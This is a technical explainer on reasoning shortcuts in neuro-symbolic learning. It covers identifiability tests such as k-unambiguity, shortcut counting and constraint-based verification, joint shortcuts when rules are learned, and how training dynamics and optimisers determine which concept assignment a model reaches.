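Adding only the exclusion rules out no readings, because none that fit the original scenes report red and green together. Adding only the new scene prevents the reader from overlooking pedestrians, since the car would then drive on, but the reader can still label pedestrians as red lights. Adding both rules this out, because the reader would then report red and green in the same scene, which the exclusion forbids.

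Pedestrians are recognised in all three remaining readings. The readings differ in whether a red light is read as a red light, read as a pedestrian or missed. Only a scene with a red light, a green light and no pedestrian could rule out missing the red light, and the exclusion forbids such a scene. Reading the red light correctly therefore requires another source of information, such as a concept label.

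An unrestricted extractor gains much less, because it could still output a lone red light for a pedestrian at a green light.

### A condition on the rule: k-unambiguity

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth give a quick test for a per-object reader in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (2023), and Marconato and colleagues restate it in the overview. The test involves only the rule. Suppose each training example is a group of k objects with one label. The rule is k-unambiguous if, whenever c and c′ are different values, k copies of c give a different label from k copies of c′.

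Addition of two digits passes because the sums 0 + 0, 1 + 1, ..., 9 + 9 are all different. The XOR of two bits fails because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0. Addition also fails if the label is only the last digit of the sum, because 0 + 0 and 5 + 5 both end in 0.

Identical groups matter because a per-object reader cannot hide an error in them. If it reads every c as c′, it reads a group of k copies of c as k copies of c′ and gets the label wrong. The argument also covers partial errors:

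1. Let p be the share of objects with the value c, and let q be the share of those that the reader takes for c′.
2. If the objects in a group are drawn independently, all k of them have the value c and are misread as c′ with probability (p·q)^k.
3. The label is wrong each time this happens, so the label error is at least (p·q)^k.
4. This particular confusion therefore affects at most a share (label error)^(1/k) of all objects.

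Adding up all possible confusions gives the published result that, when the label error is small, the concept error is at most a constant times the k-th root of the label error. The root makes this guarantee weak. With two objects per group, a label error of 1 per cent still allows one confusion to affect 10 per cent of the objects, and with five objects the limit would be about 40 per cent. In the task of finding the larger of two digits, the reader that mistakes every 0 for a 1 reaches the two-object limit exactly.

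The number of training examples needed to guarantee a concept error below ε therefore grows roughly as (1/ε)^k. For an error of 5 per cent, this factor is 400 with two objects, 8,000 with three and 3.2 million with five. The full bound multiplies this factor by constants and a logarithmic term that depend on the number of labels and how flexible the classifier is. The bound also assumes that some classifier in the chosen family gets every label right and that the trained one makes no mistakes on the training set.

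The test is reliable only if the data include groups whose members are all the same. Addition is 2-unambiguous, but MNIST-EvenOdd never adds a digit to itself and still has 35 shortcuts. Such groups eventually appear when objects are drawn independently, but a hand-picked set of pairs may contain none.

A rule can fail the test and still have no shortcuts. Subtraction gives 0 for every pair of equal digits, so it is 2-ambiguous. But if all pairs occur in the data, the reader must preserve every difference between digits, including 9 − 0 = 9, and only the correct reading does that. According to Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, a reader for an ambiguous rule can get every label right and every concept wrong. For subtraction, this would happen if the data contained only pairs of equal digits. Passing the test therefore rules out shortcuts when the data include, for every value, a group made up only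 of that value, but after a failure one still has to count the assignments.

### The unique-solution criterion

He and Li's criterion, that a task is learnable if and only if exactly one solution satisfies its constraints, also takes the data into account. For a per-object reader, each kind of object in the data becomes a variable, whose value is the reading the network gives it, and each combination becomes an equation. For example, the sum 4 + 5 = 9 gives v4 + v5 = 9. In the earlier addition example, the sums 4 + 5, 3 + 2 and 5 + 3 left six solutions, so the task becomes learnable only when the data also include 5 + 5.

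Marconato and colleagues note that this resembles the counting formula but includes only the remappings that cause concept errors on the training distribution. The two methods can therefore give very different answers. With the four sums above, He and Li's criterion finds a single solution. The counting formula also covers the six digits that never appear in the data, and the extractor can assign each of them any of ten values. That makes a million optimal remappings, of which 999,999 are shortcuts. The criterion is the right choice if the model will only ever see the digits 2 to 5; otherwise, the formula is.

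### Counting with countrss

Counting candidate remappings by hand works for digit readers and a few bits, but there are soon too many. An unrestricted extractor has 256 candidates for two yes-or-no concepts, about 17 million for three and about 10^19 for four. In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues published countrss, a program that does the counting, as part of rsbench, a collection of test tasks for reasoning shortcuts. It needs the rules and the combinations in the data, but no trained model.

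As Marconato and colleagues describe it, countrss represents each remapping as a matrix of zeros and ones, with a row for each true concept value and a column for each predicted one. A 1 marks the prediction assigned to each true value. In the driving task, a matrix that maps red lights to "pedestrian" and pedestrians to "red light" passes because every label stays correct. Another maps red lights correctly but always gives "no pedestrian", and it fails because the car would not stop for a pedestrian when there is no red light.

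The program then writes all the conditions as one logical formula whose variables are the entries of the matrix. Each solution of the formula is a remapping that satisfies the conditions. Counting such solutions is a standard problem called model counting. Exact counting is usually too slow at this size, so countrss uses an approximate counter called ApproxMC. Its estimate lies within a chosen margin of the exact number with a chosen probability.

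The method assumes disentangled concepts, so a low count from countrss is not evidence that an extractor that processes whole images is safe. Without this assumption, the matrix would grow from 10 × 10 entries for a shared digit reader to 100 × 100 for an extractor that can remap whole pairs of digits. For the 21 yes-or-no concepts of BDD-OIA, it would need more than four trillion entries.

### Shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem

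A claim that no shortcuts exist can be checked without estimating how many there are. One counterexample refutes it, but confirming it requires a proof that the intended mapping is unique. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* provides a procedure for this check. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino consider a set of neural outputs, one for each kind of object, and a mapping that assigns a concept value to each. This describes a per-object reader. Most of their theory also assumes that the mapping is one-to-one, so no two outputs share a value.

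Their opening example has four outputs, n0 to n3, which should have the values 0 to 3. The constraints are

n0 + n3 = 3 and n1 + n2 = 3.

Eight one-to-one mappings satisfy both. The values of n0 and n3 can swap, as can those of n1 and n2, which gives four mappings. Because no constraint connects the two pairs, they can also exchange values, so that n0 and n3 take 1 and 2 while n1 and n2 take 0 and 3, which gives four more. Labelling n0 as 0 leaves two mappings, and labelling n1 as well leaves only the intended one.

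In another example, the outputs n0, n1 and n2 should have the values 0, 1 and 2. The constraints require each value to be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. They connect all the outputs but allow (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) as well as (0, 1, 2). Because they fix the order of the values but not the starting value, a single label is enough to identify the right mapping.

#### The swap test

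These examples show the strengths and limits of a test that Takemura, Inoue and Nishino call discrimination. The test swaps two values in a valid mapping and checks the constraints again. If any swap produces another valid mapping, the task has a shortcut. The four outputs fail because swapping 1 and 2 turns (0, 1, 2, 3) into (0, 2, 1, 3), which is also valid.

The circular example passes the test because exchanging any two values reverses the order around the circle and breaks a constraint. The test does not detect the two shortcuts because they move all three values at once. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a task to be free of shortcuts, even if the constraints connect all the outputs.

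The test also misses concept collapse, because exchanging two values never gives two different concepts the same value. MNIST-Half with its original four sums passes the test, and the correct reading is the only one-to-one reading that fits those sums. But a network can also fit them by reading the digits 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, in which case it reads both 1 and 3 as 1. Takemura and Inoue's results on MNIST-Half suggest that trained systems learn such readings.

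#### How the verification works

The procedure uses answer set programming, in which the user states conditions and a solver finds every assignment that meets them. It has four steps:

1. Declare the neural outputs and the values they can take.
2. Add each constraint from the task, and optionally the condition that no two outputs share a value.
3. Check that the intended mapping satisfies all the constraints, then exclude it.
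4. Ask the solver for any mapping that remains.

If the solver finds no other mapping, the intended one is unique. Otherwise, each mapping it finds is a shortcut that the user can inspect. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino ran the procedure on eight tasks from rsbench and stopped each search at 10,000 mappings. CLE4EVR uses pictures of simple objects, as Kandinsky does, and SDD-OIA is a driving task like BDD-OIA.

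| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, all mappings | Shortcuts, one-to-one mappings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky, reduced | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

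For MNIST-EvenOdd, the result confirms the hand count of 35 shortcuts, and the only one-to-one shortcut is the complete exchange.

The figures for the last four tasks are much less informative. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino used between two and eight invented examples for each task instead of the datasets. More examples can only remove mappings, so a count of zero would also have held for the full data, but a large count might not. The eight examples for BDD-OIA leave at least 10,000 shortcuts, but the real training set contains many more combinations and may leave far fewer. The Kandinsky task is also reduced, from 18 concepts to 8.

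#### How hard the problem is

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino also prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete and that counting its shortcuts is #P-complete. A shortcut is easy to check once found, but no known method can always prove quickly that none exists. Counting shortcuts is, in the worst case, as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

These results describe the hardest tasks, not typical ones. On the eight test tasks, each search took about half a second or less, although the limit of 10,000 mappings cut several short. If a search ends early without finding a shortcut, the task may still have one, and only a complete search can rule that out.

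When the procedure finds a shortcut, one can repair the task by picking an output that the shortcut gets wrong, fixing it to its intended value, and searching again. Finding the smallest set of repairs is NP-hard when repairs must come from a fixed list, but this step-by-step method does not need the smallest set. The method removed all the shortcuts in six of the eight tasks. The four MNIST tasks needed only one or two fixed outputs. BDD-OIA needed all 21 and the reduced Kandinsky task all 8, which amounts to specifying the meaning of every concept by hand.

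The method did not succeed on CLE4EVR or SDD-OIA within its limit of 100 rounds. Every round fixes an output that was still free, so the method should finish after at most 8 rounds on CLE4EVR and 21 on SDD-OIA, however many shortcuts there are. The failures therefore more likely come from the implementation or the encoding of the tasks than from the NP-hardness of finding a minimal repair, to which the paper links the SDD-OIA result.

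## Check the assumptions behind the count

The count of shortcuts is valid only for tasks that meet certain conditions. Marconato and colleagues stated most of them in 2023 and restate them more generally in the overview. The table gives an example of how each can fail.

| Condition | Example of a failure | Is the correct reading still optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts can be read from the input | A parked van hides a pedestrian | Yes, but its remapping is no longer the identity |
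| The concepts are enough to determine the label | The car stops at a stop sign, but there is no such concept | No |
| Each concept vector has one label | Drivers stop at some amber lights and not at others | Only if the rules contain the right frequencies |
| The model's concepts match the real ones | The model has one concept for pedestrians and cyclists | Yes, but there is no identity to compare it with |
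| The rules are fixed and correct | The rule is XOR where it should be OR | No, if the data contain a case where the rules differ |

The overview describes digit addition and BDD-OIA as tasks in which the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. This is nearly exact for digit addition, apart from a few illegible digits, but it is an approximation for BDD-OIA's photographs of real roads.

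### Hidden concepts

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 scenes with a lone pedestrian, who is visible in 800 of them and hidden from the camera by a van in the other 200. Another 800 scenes have a similar van with nobody behind it. The labels record whether the driver braked. The driver has a better view than the camera and stops only when somebody is there.

For an image of a van, the best possible extractor assigns a probability of 0.2 to a pedestrian being present. Averaged over all 1,000 lone pedestrians, the probability it assigns to the true concept vector is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, so even the best extractor's remapping is not the identity. The formula requires the model to predict "stop" with certainty for every lone pedestrian, which is impossible here.

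The count still works for images in which everything is visible, because an optimal model must match the label probabilities for each image separately. The images with vans allow additional shortcuts. For example, an extractor that assigns probability 0.2 to a red light gives "stop" the same probability as one that assigns 0.2 to a pedestrian.

### Missing concepts

Suppose the car also stops at stop signs, but the model's only concepts are "red light" and "pedestrian". The correct concept values for a scene with only a stop sign are (0, 0), and the rules derive "go" from them. If 5 per cent of the scenes are like this, a model with perfect concepts gets 5 per cent of the labels wrong. A model that classifies stop signs as red lights gets every label right, so training favours the wrong classification.

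If some examples have concept annotations, this failure appears in the data as two scenes with the same concept vector but different labels. In other cases, no concept vector fits the label. The overview mentions that two digits cannot add up to more than 18, so an example labelled 21 would have an empty compatible set.

Faulty annotations can cause a similar conflict. In BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues found many examples labelled "turn left" where the concepts needed for a left turn were annotated as absent. Training DeepProbLog on the concept annotations raised its average concept F1 from 39.4 to 60.5, but the concepts for left turns still collapsed.

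### Rules that allow two labels

A smaller version of the amber-light example shows how many optima the count can miss. It has one concept, with the values clear, amber and red. The rules give "go" for clear, "stop" for red, and "stop" with probability 0.7 for amber.

There are 27 deterministic remappings of the three values, and only the identity gives the right label probabilities for all three. The formula therefore finds no shortcuts. But an extractor could also give an amber light these probabilities, for any t from 0 to 1:

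- amber: t
- red: 0.7 · (1 − t)
- clear: 0.3 · (1 − t)

The probability of "stop" is then 0.7t + 0.7(1 − t) = 0.7, as it should be. Every value of t below 1 gives a mixed shortcut, so there are infinitely many. None of them is a combination of deterministic optima, because the identity is the only deterministic optimum. Extremality doesn't rule them out either, because it only ensures that a mixture of red and clear never makes a label certain, and an amber light doesn't require a certain label.

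Mixtures may even be the only optima if the rules list the permitted labels without their frequencies. The version of DeepProbLog that Marconato and colleagues analysed in 2023 divides the probability equally among the labels that a concept vector permits, so reading an amber light correctly gives "stop" a probability of 0.5. If drivers stop at 70 per cent of amber lights, the correct reading is no longer optimal, and no other deterministic reading gives 0.7 either. The extractor has to mix in some red, for example with a probability of 0.6 for amber and 0.4 for red, which gives "stop" a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7.

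Before relying on a count of zero, one should check that the rules derive exactly one label from every concept vector in the data. One-directional rules such as "if there is a red light, stop" often fail this test.

### Mismatched concepts and wrong rules

The formula compares each remapping with the identity, which exists only if the true and predicted concepts have the same values. Suppose the designers define a single concept "person" for both pedestrians and cyclists. They intend the model to read both as "person", even though this merges two kinds of real object. Before counting shortcuts, someone has to specify which mergers are acceptable. Marconato and colleagues call this setting unexplored in the overview and expect it to make shortcuts more likely, but they have no result for it.

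A wrong rule can go unnoticed for the same reason as a wrong concept. Suppose the true label is C1 OR C2, but the designers write C1 XOR C2. The two rules differ only for (1, 1), where the correct reading gives the wrong label. An unrestricted extractor can read (1, 1) as (0, 1) and get every label right. It has 16 optimal readings, and all of them misread (1, 1). A per-object reader can't get every label right, because each of its four possible readings gives at least one wrong label. High label accuracy is therefore some evidence for the rule if each object must be read separately, but not if the extractor is unrestricted.

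### When the model also learns the rules

Some models learn their inference layer from data. They include concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then usually apply a simple layer to them, and neuro-symbolic systems that learn a table of rules. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of shortcuts to these models.

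When a model learns its rule, changes in the concepts and the rule can cancel out. Suppose the label is C1 OR C2 and the extractor flips both bits. This produces wrong labels under the fixed rule, but a model that learns its rule can still get every label right by assigning 0 to (1, 1) and 1 to every other pair.

| True bits | Correct label | Flipped reading | Label from the learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
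| (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | 1 |

This model has learned the right concepts under other names. Swapping the names 0 and 1 in both the extractor and the rule recovers the original task, so Bortolotti and colleagues treat the solution as equivalent to the intended one. More generally, they allow the concepts to be reordered and the values of each concept to be renamed one for one, provided the learned rule undoes both changes exactly. Any other optimal pair of concepts and rule is a joint reasoning shortcut.

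In the driving task, an extractor that swaps red lights and pedestrians has only changed the order of the concepts, and "red light or pedestrian" means the same after the swap. By this definition the swap is harmless, provided that somebody names the concepts after training by comparing them with annotated images. If the designers fixed the names beforehand, the ambulance that reuses them still drives at pedestrians. The swap is an ordinary shortcut but not a joint one, which makes it an exception to the overview's description of every ordinary shortcut as also joint.

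### Ambiguities that renaming cannot repair

Three kinds of error remain after any renaming, and two bits are enough to show each of them.

An extractor may merge concepts. Under OR, for example, it can map (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) all to (0, 1), and relabeling its output cannot recover the difference between them.

An extractor may also keep all four vectors distinct, and so lose no information, but mix up the two bits. Suppose it swaps (0, 0) and (0, 1) and leaves the other two vectors unchanged. The first predicted bit is still correct, but the second now means "the two true bits are equal", which is neither of the original concepts. A rule that gives the label 0 only for the predicted vector (0, 1) still gets every label right.

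Finally, a model may learn the right concepts but the wrong rule. If (0, 1) never occurs in training, the rule "the label is C1" fits the other three combinations as well as OR does, but it gives the wrong label when (0, 1) appears.

### How the count changes

The formula now counts the pairs of a remapping α and a deterministic rule β for which β(α(g)) is the correct label for every g in the support. Bortolotti and colleagues subtract all the harmless pairs from this total, instead of just the identity. Two bits have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 harmless pairs, because there are two ways to order the concepts and two ways to name the values of each.

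| Rule and extractor, all four combinations in the data | Optimal readings, rule fixed | Optimal pairs, rule learned | Harmless pairs | Joint shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, unrestricted | 27 | 216 | 8 | 208 |
| XOR, unrestricted | 16 | 168 | 8 | 160 |
| OR, per-object reader | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| XOR, per-object reader | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A per-object reader can produce only two of the eight harmless pairs, because it must rename both bits the same way and cannot swap them. The count should subtract only the pairs the extractor can produce, or the result may be negative. In the last row, learning the rule even removes a shortcut, because flipping both bits becomes a harmless renaming.

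The counts grow quickly as the number of values increases. Bortolotti and colleagues extended countrss to joint shortcuts and applied it to MNIST-SumParity, where the task is to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. The larger figures in the table are estimates.

| Digits | Shortcuts, rule fixed | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused parts of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
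| 0 to 2 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 0 to 3 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 0 to 5 | 2,980 | 4.5 × 10^11 | 17,400 |
| 0 to 7 | 262,000 | 5.4 × 10^20 | 4.2 million |

The second row can be checked by hand. With a fixed rule, the reader must either preserve whether each digit is odd or even or reverse it for every digit. Each option allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 readings, which makes 32. The published figure fits if the two outputs may also change places, giving 64 readings, one of them correct. (The paper's main text speaks of 64 shortcuts for digits up to 4, but the figures match the digits 0 to 3.)

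Most of the joint shortcuts differ only in parts of the rule that the model never uses. A reader that outputs one value for even digits and another for odd ones uses four of the 16 entries in the rule table. Each of the other 12 can take either value, which gives 4,096 versions of the same behaviour. These versions count as one in the last column, so that column is the better guide to how many different solutions there are.

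When the rule is learned as well, a count of zero guarantees that every model with the maximum likelihood has learned the right concepts and the right rule, up to renaming. This guarantee requires the same conditions as the one for fixed rules, including extremality.

### Experiments with learned rules

Bortolotti and colleagues compared models on ordinary digit addition and on MNIST-SumParity. The data contained all pairs of digits, and the reader processed each digit separately. Addition has no joint shortcuts in this setting. If the reader gave two different digits a and b the same value, the model could not distinguish a + a from b + b, whatever rule it learned.

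The evaluation first matched the predicted concept values to the true ones as well as possible, so that harmless renamings did not lower the concept scores. It scored each learned rule by applying it to the true concepts, renamed to fit that matching. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs. Only DeepProbLog was given the correct rule. Deep Symbolic Learning learns a truth table together with the concepts.

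| Model | Addition: labels | Addition: concepts | Addition: rule | Parity: labels | Parity: concepts | Parity: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 98 | 99 | given | 99 | 43 | given |
| Concept bottleneck model | 98 | 99 | 100 | 90 | 9 | 54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 96 | 98 | 100 | 94 | 7 | 52 |
| The same with probabilistic logic | 91 | 92 | 90 | 99 | 7 | 50 |
| Self-explainable neural network | 97 | 80 | 75 | 99 | 49 | 53 |

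Most models learned both parts well on addition. On parity, the models still predicted the labels well, but the rules they learned did about as well as guessing. Deep Symbolic Learning read 20 per cent of the digits correctly, as one would expect if it used one value for all even digits and another for all odd ones.

The addition results also depended on the objective. Without its small entropy term, the concept bottleneck model's concept score fell from 99 to 74 and its rule score from 100 to 37, although its label score stayed at 98. A high label score therefore does not guarantee that training has reached the optimum that the theorem applies to, even for a task without joint shortcuts.

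In a second experiment, the training data contained every combination of even and odd digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can then reduce each digit to 0 for even or 1 for odd and subtract the second from the first. This gives the right label for every training pair, but −1 for the missing combination. The next table shows the results of giving the concept bottleneck model labels for the digits, training its rule directly on true digits, or doing both.

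| Extra supervision | Labels, familiar pairs | Labels, even digit then odd | Rule, even digit then odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1 | 47 |
| Rule only | 99 | 1 | 58 |
| Digits only | 97 | 40 | 31 |
| Digits and rule | 97 | 97 | 69 |

Digit labels alone were not enough, because they don't determine the rule for pairs that never occur. Training the rule alone did not help either, because the digits could still be wrong. Using both restored the labels, though the rule score of 69 had a standard deviation of 27 points between runs.

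On the complete parity task, adding reconstruction, entropy and contrastive learning to digit labels did not improve the concepts or the rule. Contrastive learning, which trains the model to give altered versions of an image the same concepts, did reduce concept collapse. A remedy that works with fixed rules therefore needs a separate test on models that learn their own rules.

### Concepts from foundation models

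Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data. Vision-language models, which relate images to text, are one example. Developers use foundation models to annotate concepts or as a starting point for the extractor, so people have less to annotate. Whether this prevents shortcuts depends first on whether the concepts are right.

The evidence so far is about the accuracy of foundation models. Marconato and colleagues report that two 2025 studies, by Debole and colleagues and by Wüst and colleagues, found that these models can fail to identify some basic visual concepts. Their overview also cites work on hallucinations and on limited logical and conceptual consistency. These findings are reasons to check the annotations, but a wrong annotation leads to a reasoning shortcut only if the predicted labels are still correct.

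In the addition example, suppose the training data contain 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, and the annotating model marks every 4 as a 5. The reader can match both the annotations and the sums by also reading 5 as 4, so training doesn't reveal the mistake. If the data also contain 5 + 5, the annotations conflict with the sums and the loss cannot reach its minimum. Such a conflict exposes only annotation errors that the rules and the data would have ruled out anyway.

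If developers use a foundation model's concepts without further training, the labels cannot shift those concepts towards a shortcut, so any errors in them are ordinary recognition errors. A rule learned from these concepts can still be wrong, as in the two-bit example without (0, 1).

Marconato and colleagues expect pre-training to have some of the same effect as concept labels and training on several tasks, because a model that matches huge numbers of images with captions probably has to separate elementary concepts such as colour and shape. The argument is plausible, but they cite no experiment that measures whether pre-training reduces the number of shortcuts.

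The closest parallel in language models is what Stein and colleagues (2025) call symbol hallucinations. According to the overview, a model prompted to produce concepts and a program for a task may invent poorly grounded symbols and still reach high accuracy. The result resembles a joint shortcut but has a different cause, since there is no fixed knowledge whose ambiguity could explain it. Marconato and colleagues see a similar possible link to the question-answering shortcuts that Jiang and Bansal described, in which the facts may be right but the reasoning is not. They treat both as analogies. It is still unknown whether foundation models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, and Marconato and colleagues expect the answer to require extending the theory to models without separate concepts and rules.

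## Estimate which permitted assignment training will reach

Counting shortcuts identifies the optimal readings but does not predict which one gradient descent will find. For the XOR of two bits, a per-object reader has two optimal readings, the correct one and one that swaps 0 and 1. The count is the same however often training ends at the swapped reading. An estimate has to consider the extractor's initial probabilities, how training changes them, and what the network can represent along the way.

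### How an early lead grows

Suppose an extractor computes a score, called a logit, for each concept vector. A softmax layer turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Let p be the probability of one vector and P the total probability of all vectors compatible with the label. Training maximises ln P.

1. Raising a vector's logit slightly increases its own probability at the rate p(1 − p) and lowers the probability p′ of every other vector at the rate p · p′.
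2. If the vector is compatible, P therefore grows at the rate p(1 − p) − p(P − p) = p(1 − P).
3. Dividing by P gives the gradient of ln P, which is p(1 − P)/P.
4. If the vector is incompatible, the same calculation gives −p.

The factor (1 − P)/P is the same for every compatible vector, so each vector's logit rises in proportion to its current probability. Suppose an image shows a lone pedestrian, and the extractor gives almost no probability to a red light and a pedestrian together. Then P is 0.8 and the factor is 0.25.

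| Reading | Probability | Change in logit, step size 1 | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light alone (wrong, but compatible) | 0.5 | +0.125 | 0.538 |
| Pedestrian alone (correct) | 0.3 | +0.075 | 0.307 |
| Clear road (incompatible) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.155 |

Training makes both compatible readings more probable, but the wrong one's lead grows. If training continues in very small steps, the wrong reading has a probability of 0.78 and the correct one 0.21 when the probability of "stop" reaches 0.99. When "stop" reaches 0.999, the wrong reading has about 0.90 and the correct one about 0.10.

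In *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*, Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023) study classifiers whose training examples each come with several permitted answers, just as a label can have several compatible vectors. They prove that, for a single softmax layer and one training input, all the probability eventually goes to the permitted answer that was most probable at the start. The proof does not carry over exactly to deeper networks, but a network with ten hidden layers behaved similarly in their simulation.

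They also propose a loss that raises the logits of all permitted answers by the same amount, which keeps the ratios between their probabilities constant. This stops an early lead from growing, but it gives the correct answer no advantage.

Once P reaches 1, the factor (1 − P)/P is zero and the logits stop changing. Galván-López and colleagues therefore note that standard gradient training has no mechanism for escaping a shortcut.

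### Initialisation, pretraining and the choice of optimiser

If training used a single image, the random initial weights would decide which permitted assignment it reaches. In a real extractor, the same weights process all images, so an update for one image also changes the predictions for others. Training on the other images can therefore reinforce the assignment that was initially most probable or replace it with another.

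Pretraining helps if it makes the correct reading more probable than the alternatives before training on the labels begins. In the example above, swapping the probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 would make the same gradient favour the pedestrian. But pretraining on general images may provide useful visual features without linking them to the concept names in the rules.

Gao and Jiang (2026) tested a network of this kind in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*. Its features came from training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while its last layer started from random weights. The task was to tell birds from cats when the only labels were the number of cats in each group of four photographs. Each training set had two groups with one cat, two with two cats and two with three cats. These counts allow 9,216 assignments of "bird" and "cat" to the 24 photographs.

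Gao and Jiang kept the features fixed and trained only the last layer, starting from 24 combinations of training set and initial weights. They trained from each combination with four update rules, which differed in how a correction to one photograph affected the predictions for the others. All 96 runs fitted every count, but for each combination the four rules led to four different assignments. In 93 runs, the model assigned the wrong label to at least one training photograph. Two runs from the same combination typically gave different labels to 10 of the 24 photographs.

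In a second experiment, they trained the whole network on 1,024 photographs with two standard optimisers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. Of 32 initial networks, 28 fitted all the counts with both optimisers. In all 28 cases, the two optimisers reached different assignments, which differed on a median of 90 photographs, so at least one of each pair was wrong. Across the 60 models that fitted the counts, each additional percentage point of mislabelled training photographs was associated with a loss of about one percentage point in accuracy on new photographs, compared with a network trained on the true labels.

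These errors affect individual photographs. The counts rule out a fixed exchange, such as reading every bird as a cat, because it would turn a group with one cat into a group with three. The experiments therefore show how training reaches one of many partly wrong assignments, and that a developer who changes the optimiser may get different concepts from the same data and initial network.

### Predicting each concept separately

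Most NeSy predictors treat concepts as independent given the input. The extractor predicts each concept separately, and the probability of a concept vector is the product of the individual probabilities. This makes the sum over compatible vectors much easier to compute, but it limits how the extractor can represent uncertainty.

This is why such an extractor cannot divide its probability evenly between a lone red light and a lone pedestrian. Trying to split the probability evenly does more harm for two images with the XOR label 1. Giving (0, 1) and (1, 0) equal weight requires each digit to be a 1 with probability 0.5. All four pairs then get 0.25, so half the probability falls on the wrong label and the model no longer solves the task.

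van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, prove that this limitation is the usual case. For a given scene, take the set of vectors that the competing readings would assign. An extractor with independent concepts can spread its probability over the whole set and keep the label certain only if the set fixes some concepts and contains every combination of the others. To represent every possible weighting, the set may contain at most two vectors, and they may differ in only one concept. A rule that ignores its second concept meets this condition. XOR does not, because its two compatible vectors differ in both bits.

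The label likelihood therefore pushes such an extractor towards one reading. For a per-object reader, one can also work out which. Let u be the probability that it reads a true 1 as 1, and v the probability that it reads a true 0 as 1. If all four pairs are equally common and both u and v are close to 0.5, the average log-likelihood is approximately

−0.69 + (u − v)².

Gradient ascent widens the existing gap between u and v, so a reader that starts with u = 0.51 and v = 0.49 moves towards the correct reading, while one that starts with the values swapped moves towards the flip. If the random initial weights favour neither direction, each outcome has probability one half. In the experiment by van Krieken and colleagues, all 20 runs learned to predict the XOR labels, and 11 of them learned the flip.

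Dropping the independence assumption is not enough to make the trained extractor's probabilities reflect this uncertainty. The next table compares extractors on XOR and on the rule "the digits are not both 1", which has no shortcuts for a per-object reader. A joint extractor has one output for each pair of digits. An autoregressive extractor predicts the first digit, then predicts the second given the first. The equal-weight objective encourages the extractor to give every compatible vector the same probability. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

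| Extractor and objective | "Not both 1": concept accuracy | XOR: label accuracy | XOR: concept accuracy | XOR: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, label likelihood | 99.9% | 99.8% | 45.0% ± 51.0 | 55.0 |
| Joint, label likelihood | 69.3% | 99.7% | 53.6% ± 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Joint, equal weights | 75.7% | 99.7% | 45.6% ± 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Autoregressive, label likelihood | 99.9% | 99.9% | 45.0% ± 51.0 | 55.0 |
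| Autoregressive, equal weights | 88.8% | 99.9% | 51.0% ± 12.6 | 10.2 |

The standard deviation of 51 points in two of the XOR rows comes from runs that read nearly all the digits correctly or nearly all incorrectly. With the label likelihood, the joint and autoregressive extractors were also overconfident, although both can represent an even split. Only the equal-weight objective reduced the calibration error, but it did not make the concepts more accurate.

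The joint extractor also did badly on the rule "not both 1". It treats (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) as three unrelated outputs, so the rule has shortcuts for this extractor, as OR does.

In 2025, Faronius and Dos Martires disputed that the independence assumption causes problems in typical tasks. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that this claim was based on a test problem with the rule "not both 1", where a model that makes independent predictions has no shortcut to be uncertain about.

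### When the choice becomes final

Under some conditions, the probability of the correct labels indicates when training can no longer switch to another reading. For a pair of images with the XOR label 1, suppose the reader's prediction for the first image has to change from 0 to 1. At some point, both values must have a probability of 0.5. If q is the probability that the second digit is a 1, the probability of the label at that point is

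0.5 · q + 0.5 · (1 − q) = 0.5.

The result is 0.5 whatever the second prediction is. Once the label probability is above 0.5, small gradient steps cannot change the first prediction, because the label probability would have to fall and these steps never lower it.

Gao and Jiang prove a general version for extractors with fixed features and independent predictions. They assume that any two compatible assignments differ in at least two concept values, that each update uses the whole training set, and that the steps are not too large. Under these conditions, once the model gives the training labels a joint probability above one half, its current concept assignment is compatible and will not change again, even if that assignment is wrong.

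They tested this by changing the update rule as soon as each of the 96 bird-and-cat runs passed the threshold. One of the changes was to a rule that had led to a different assignment from the same starting point. Every photograph kept its label in all 288 continuations. The median run passed the threshold after 65 per cent of the updates it needed to meet the fitting criterion, so the assignment was fixed well before training ended.

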